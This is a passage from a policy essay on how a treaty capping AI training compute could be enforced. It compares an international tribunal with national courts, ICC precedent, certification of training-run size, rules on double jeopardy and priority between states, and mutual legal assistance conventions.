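A tribunal's clearest advantage would be a single reading of the treaty's technical terms. In the example case the run was so large that the reading hardly matters, but other runs will come close to the ceiling. Suppose another American company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. To save memory, its chips discard some intermediate results and calculate them again later. An earlier version of the model, of the same size, wrote 5 trillion of the tokens. The size of the run then depends on what counts as training:

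| Operations counted | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training by the usual formula | 8.4×10^23 | 8.4×10^23 |
| Repeated calculations | 2.8×10^23 | 1.12×10^24 |
| Writing part of the training text | 2×10^23 | 1.32×10^24 |

Police arrest the company's founder during a visit to Paris. The French judges use the usual formula, find that the run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, and acquit. A year later the founder flies to Tokyo. Japan is also a party to the treaty, and its judges count every operation and convict. Unless the treaty specifies how to count, both rulings are reasonable.

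The French acquittal would not protect the founder in Japan. The main UN human rights treaty forbids trying a person twice for the same offence, but the committee that monitors it held in 1987 that this applies only within one state. That case concerned an Italian who had served a Swiss sentence for helping to exchange ransom money and was then convicted of the same offence in Italy. Article 5 of Japan's penal code expressly allows a second punishment after a foreign judgment, though the court must make allowance for any sentence already served abroad. French law, by contrast, bars a new trial for a crime committed abroad once a foreign court has given a final verdict and any sentence has been served. Under the Schengen rules, a French acquittal would also prevent a trial in Germany. *The Archipelago and the Wheel* (Langer, 2015) says it is still under debate whether a ban on double trials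 limits states that use universal jurisdiction.

A tribunal could solve both problems for the treaty's parties. Its appeal judges would decide what counts as training, and its verdicts could bind national courts, as the ICC's do under the Rome Statute, which bars other courts from trying a person for a crime of which the ICC has convicted or acquitted them.

### Deciding who tries a suspect

ICC judges also decide whether a case belongs to their court or to a state. In 2013 they ruled that Libya could try its former intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, but had to surrender Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the former ruler's son. Libya never handed him over. No one has even this limited authority to decide between two national courts that both seek to try the same suspect.

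Governments would probably rarely compete for jurisdiction over AI cases, since most would prefer that another country make the arrest. A tribunal might help more by taking cases that no government wanted. But a government unwilling to try an American executive might be just as unwilling to hand the executive over to a tribunal.

### Warrants that nobody carries out

A French judge can only ask for another country's help unless a treaty requires that country to give it, while ICC member states must carry out the ICC's warrants and supply it with evidence. Langer thinks the state where a crime took place may cooperate more readily with the ICC than with a foreign court. He also points out that the ICC has no police, even in The Hague.

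The International Criminal Court has issued 68 arrest warrants, according to *Explainer-What is the International Criminal Court?* (van den Berg, 2026). The *International Criminal Court case tracker* lists 77 defendants as of 12 November 2026. Of these, 33 were still at large, though some may be dead or in national custody. Only 15 had been convicted, five of them for tampering with witnesses in a single case.

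Human Rights Watch (2025) named Italy, Hungary and Tajikistan as ICC member states that had recently failed to cooperate in arresting wanted people on their territory. ICC judges found that Hungary broke its obligations when it let Netanyahu visit Budapest in April 2025. *Obligations, up in the Air?* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) reported that he flew over several member states on his way to Washington in July 2026. The court can refer a member that does not comply to the ICC Assembly of States Parties, which has noted "with concern" the damage done by ignored requests but has no real penalty to impose.

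The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia indicted 161 people, and by 2011 none of them was still at large. The UN Security Council had created it, so every state had to cooperate, and the European Union and NATO put pressure on governments that sheltered suspects. An AI tribunal could get the same authority only if neither the United States nor China used its veto.

Without that authority, a tribunal could demand evidence from the treaty's parties, which is more than national courts can do when they request it from each other. It could not make the American company hand over its training logs in Texas. It might also come to depend on the governments that did help. The UN tribunal for Rwanda never charged anyone from the Rwandan Patriotic Front, which still governs the country. When prosecutors began to investigate the Front, the government threatened to stop cooperating on all the other cases.

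### Sanctions against a court instead of a country

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the whole ICC. Earlier sanctions had covered individual judges and prosecutors. Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, reported that the new ones freeze any assets the court has in the United States and give American companies and individuals six months to stop doing business with it. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, called this an ultimatum to the court and its supporters. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," and he expects American allies to join in.

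Venezuela and Chad had already announced their withdrawal from the court in July, about two weeks after Rubio promised to dismantle it, according to Justice in Conflict's *Under pressure from Washington, states are withdrawing from the ICC* (2026). By October, AFP's *ICC* (2026) described the court as going through the hardest period in its history.

A tribunal would still give its members some protection. French ministers could say that the charges came from The Hague, and all members would share the costs of the trial. But one country would have to arrest the executive, and another would have to host the court. A 2002 US law already authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans held by the ICC. A tribunal would also give an opponent a single target. Washington could cripple it by cutting it off from its banks and software suppliers, without pressuring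 every member.

### Which court people would accept

The philosophers Hannah Arendt and Karl Jaspers argued that Adolf Eichmann's crimes were crimes against all humanity, so a court representing humanity should have judged him rather than an Israeli one. Langer builds on this argument and concludes that the ICC is more legitimate than a national court using universal jurisdiction, other things being equal, though he still thinks national trials are legitimate enough to continue. More than 160 states helped draft the ICC's Rome Statute, and the court's members elect the judges, control the budget and can change the rules. No two judges may come from the same country. A trial under universal jurisdiction applies one country's statute, usually in that country's language, before judges whom foreigners had no part in choosing.

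Much of this would also apply to an AI tribunal. An American executive might reasonably prefer judges from Brazil, Kenya and Japan to three French ones. But Langer gives great weight to the consent of ICC members, who accept the court's authority over their own territory and nationals. The United States would have consented to neither the AI tribunal nor a trial in Paris. If only European countries joined, the tribunal would also look like a European court.

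A tribunal would not necessarily choose its defendants more fairly, either. When Langer wrote, the ICC had opened investigations only in Africa, and he thought that both it and national courts had concentrated on politically weak defendants. The ICC has since issued warrants for Netanyahu and Russian president Vladimir Putin. Those warrants partly answer the complaint about the court's focus on Africa, but no state has arrested either man.

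### What national courts already have

National courts already have police, prisons and a budget, whereas the ICC relies on states even to imprison the people it convicts. The ICC gave its first verdict in 2012, 14 years after states adopted the Rome Statute. If a new AI tribunal took that long, the ceiling in the treaty might be badly out of date before anyone stood trial. A French court could hear a case as soon as the offence was in force, although the trial itself would be slow.

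The ICC's budget for 2026 is about 196 million euros, according to van den Berg. That would pay for 22 trials as expensive as Hissène Habré's in Senegal. The comparison is unfair to the ICC, which investigates whole wars and pursues leaders who are hard to reach. An AI tribunal would have simpler cases, but so few that its judges might wait years for a defendant. A list of judges the parties could call on when needed would cost less than a permanent tribunal.

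### Certifying the size of a run

Drafters could give national courts some of a tribunal's advantages without creating one. To prevent the dispute between Paris and Tokyo, the treaty's inspectors could publish a counting method, apply it to any disputed run, and send courts a certificate with the result.

Judges could not treat a certificate against the accused as final. In Bönisch v. Austria (1985), a meat producer was on trial for exceeding the limit on a harmful substance in smoked meat. The court's expert was the director of the institute whose findings had started the case. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was unfair because the defence had no expert of equal standing. An AI defendant would need access to the inspectors' data and an expert to challenge it. A certificate that the run was below the ceiling could be binding, however, since it would only help the accused,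 and the founder could then have shown one in Tokyo.

Certification would make verdicts more consistent and spare small countries from finding their own experts. It would help less with a run in Texas, because the inspectors would have no access and would sometimes have to report that they could not tell.

### Priority and second trials

A rule on subsidiarity would settle which country has the first claim to jurisdiction. *Universal Jurisdiction over International Crimes and Gross Human Rights Violations* (Ryngaert, 2015) treats subsidiarity as a procedure for avoiding clashes between states that all claim jurisdiction. The Institut de droit international, an association of leading international lawyers, made subsidiarity one of the limits on universal jurisdiction in a 2005 resolution. *Universal Jurisdiction over International Crimes and the Institut de droit international* (Kreß, 2006)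 examines that resolution.

It is less clear whether states must follow the principle of subsidiarity without a treaty. *Universal Jurisdiction and the Principle of Subsidiarity*, by Scharf, Manchester and Corso (Boston University, 2026), examines national laws and court decisions to consider whether subsidiarity is only a political practice, a rule of customary law, or a general principle that binds every state. An AI treaty could avoid this uncertainty by writing the rule down.

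Jessberger, Kaleck and Schueller (2010), in *Concurring Criminal Jurisdictions under International Law*, warned that states that apply the principle too widely may decline a case against a particular suspect by pointing to the suspect's home state. To prevent this, the AI treaty could give the states of territory and nationality 60 days to charge the suspect with the treaty offence itself. A general American inquiry into AI safety would not count. If none of these states brought charges in that time, the party holding the suspect would proceed.

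The treaty should also make each party's final verdict binding on the others, unless the trial was a sham. France's acquittal of the founder would then have prevented the trial in Japan. But a government could still protect a favoured developer with a quick, friendly acquittal. Without a tribunal, a court in another country would have to decide whether the trial had been genuine. A rule on priority also wouldn't help if no party wanted the case.

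### Disputes between governments

France and Japan could take their disagreement about counting to the International Court of Justice. The court's interpretation would bind both of them and would probably persuade judges elsewhere. The court could also rule that a party had failed to prosecute, as it did in Belgium v. Senegal.

The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, so the founder could not bring the case. The court is also slow, taking more than three years to decide Belgium's case against Senegal, and it could not overturn a conviction itself. In 2004 it ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that Texas did not have to comply, and the state executed one of the 51 that August.

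In the European Union, a national judge who is unsure what an EU law means can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and then decides the case using its answer. An AI treaty could set up a small panel of judges to answer such questions. This would provide most of a tribunal's consistency at a much lower cost. The panel would not need to arrest suspects, but it would depend on national judges to send it questions.

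### Specialist and shared prosecutors

The countries that convicted Syrian officials had police and prosecutors who worked almost entirely on such cases. A similar unit for AI would need engineers who could read training logs, and few countries would have enough cases to justify one. Several parties could solve the skill shortage by sharing a unit. But its members could face the same political pressure as any other prosecutor if they still answered to their own justice ministers.

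A shared prosecutor's office could go further. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which opened in 2021, investigates fraud against the EU budget and brings its cases in the national courts of 24 member states. Its prosecutors may not take instructions from governments. A similar office for AI cases could decide where to bring a case, and a French minister could truthfully tell the US government that France had no power to drop it. However, EU members already share a court and trust one another's legal systems. A wider group of states would find it much harder to hand over control of prosecutions, and national police would still have to make the arrests.

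### The Ljubljana–The Hague Convention

The best model for help with evidence is a convention that states adopted in Ljubljana in May 2023. It covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and states may opt in to further crimes listed in annexes. It sets out how parties send requests and what help to give, including searches, witness statements, hearings by video and joint investigation teams (Bisset 2025, *Inter-state cooperation in prosecuting international crimes*). The Rome Statute has no such system for cooperation between states. An AI treaty could copy these rules, or states could try to add the AI offence to the convention as another annex.

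The convention also has weaknesses that an AI treaty should avoid. It keeps the usual exception for a state's security and "other essential interests", and Bisset notes how easily governments can classify information as a security matter. They could easily do this with records of a large training run. The convention also does not forbid a second trial, though a party may refuse to help with one. Bisset doubts the whole model because its drafters took much of it from the UN convention on organised crime, which small studies suggest investigators seldom use. She would prefer a treaty that removed the traditional grounds for refusal.

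Switzerland wanted the Ljubljana–The Hague Convention to cover only extradition and legal assistance, so that more states would join. The states leading the negotiations insisted that it also define the crimes and require parties to prosecute them, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *The Ljubljana–The Hague Convention on Mutual Legal Assistance*. In August 2026, the Dutch government's record of the convention, Treaty Database's *Ljubljana–The Hague Convention*, listed 40 signatories, but only Latvia had ratified it. The United States, China and Britain had not signed.

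France added a reservation that its courts may prosecute only people who habitually live in France, and only at the public prosecutor's request. A similar reservation to the AI treaty would prevent the prosecution of a visitor such as the executive. The AI treaty would therefore have to forbid reservations to its rule on jurisdiction. A separate agreement on evidence might still attract governments unwilling to put developers on trial.

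### National courts first and a tribunal later

Parties could begin with national trials and add a tribunal once more states had joined. If the tribunal followed the ICC's principle of complementarity, national courts would keep most cases and the tribunal would take those that states could not or would not try. The Lieber Institute's *Pushing Boundaries* (2026) describes trials of foreigners found on a state's territory as one way for ICC members to take the lead. Langer opposes applying complementarity to such trials because he thinks a court with no link to the crime has no special claim to try it. He would give the ICC priority but have it usually defer to the national court, for example when the suspect and witnesses are already in that country.

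Langer's version would suit AI cases. France could try the founder of a small company, and the tribunal could claim a case that France was about to drop under American pressure. The tribunal and national courts would need to share evidence and transfer cases, as the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals did with national courts, but they might not do so unprompted. Langer found that universal jurisdiction complaints were brought against more than 200 people between 2002 and 2009, but only two of them were suspects in situations that the ICC was investigating.

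A later tribunal would improve consistency and could act when a national prosecutor yielded to pressure. It would still need states to arrest suspects, and it would bring no new power over non-parties. It might also never be created. The Genocide Convention of 1948 provided for trials before an international court, but states took another fifty years to agree on one.
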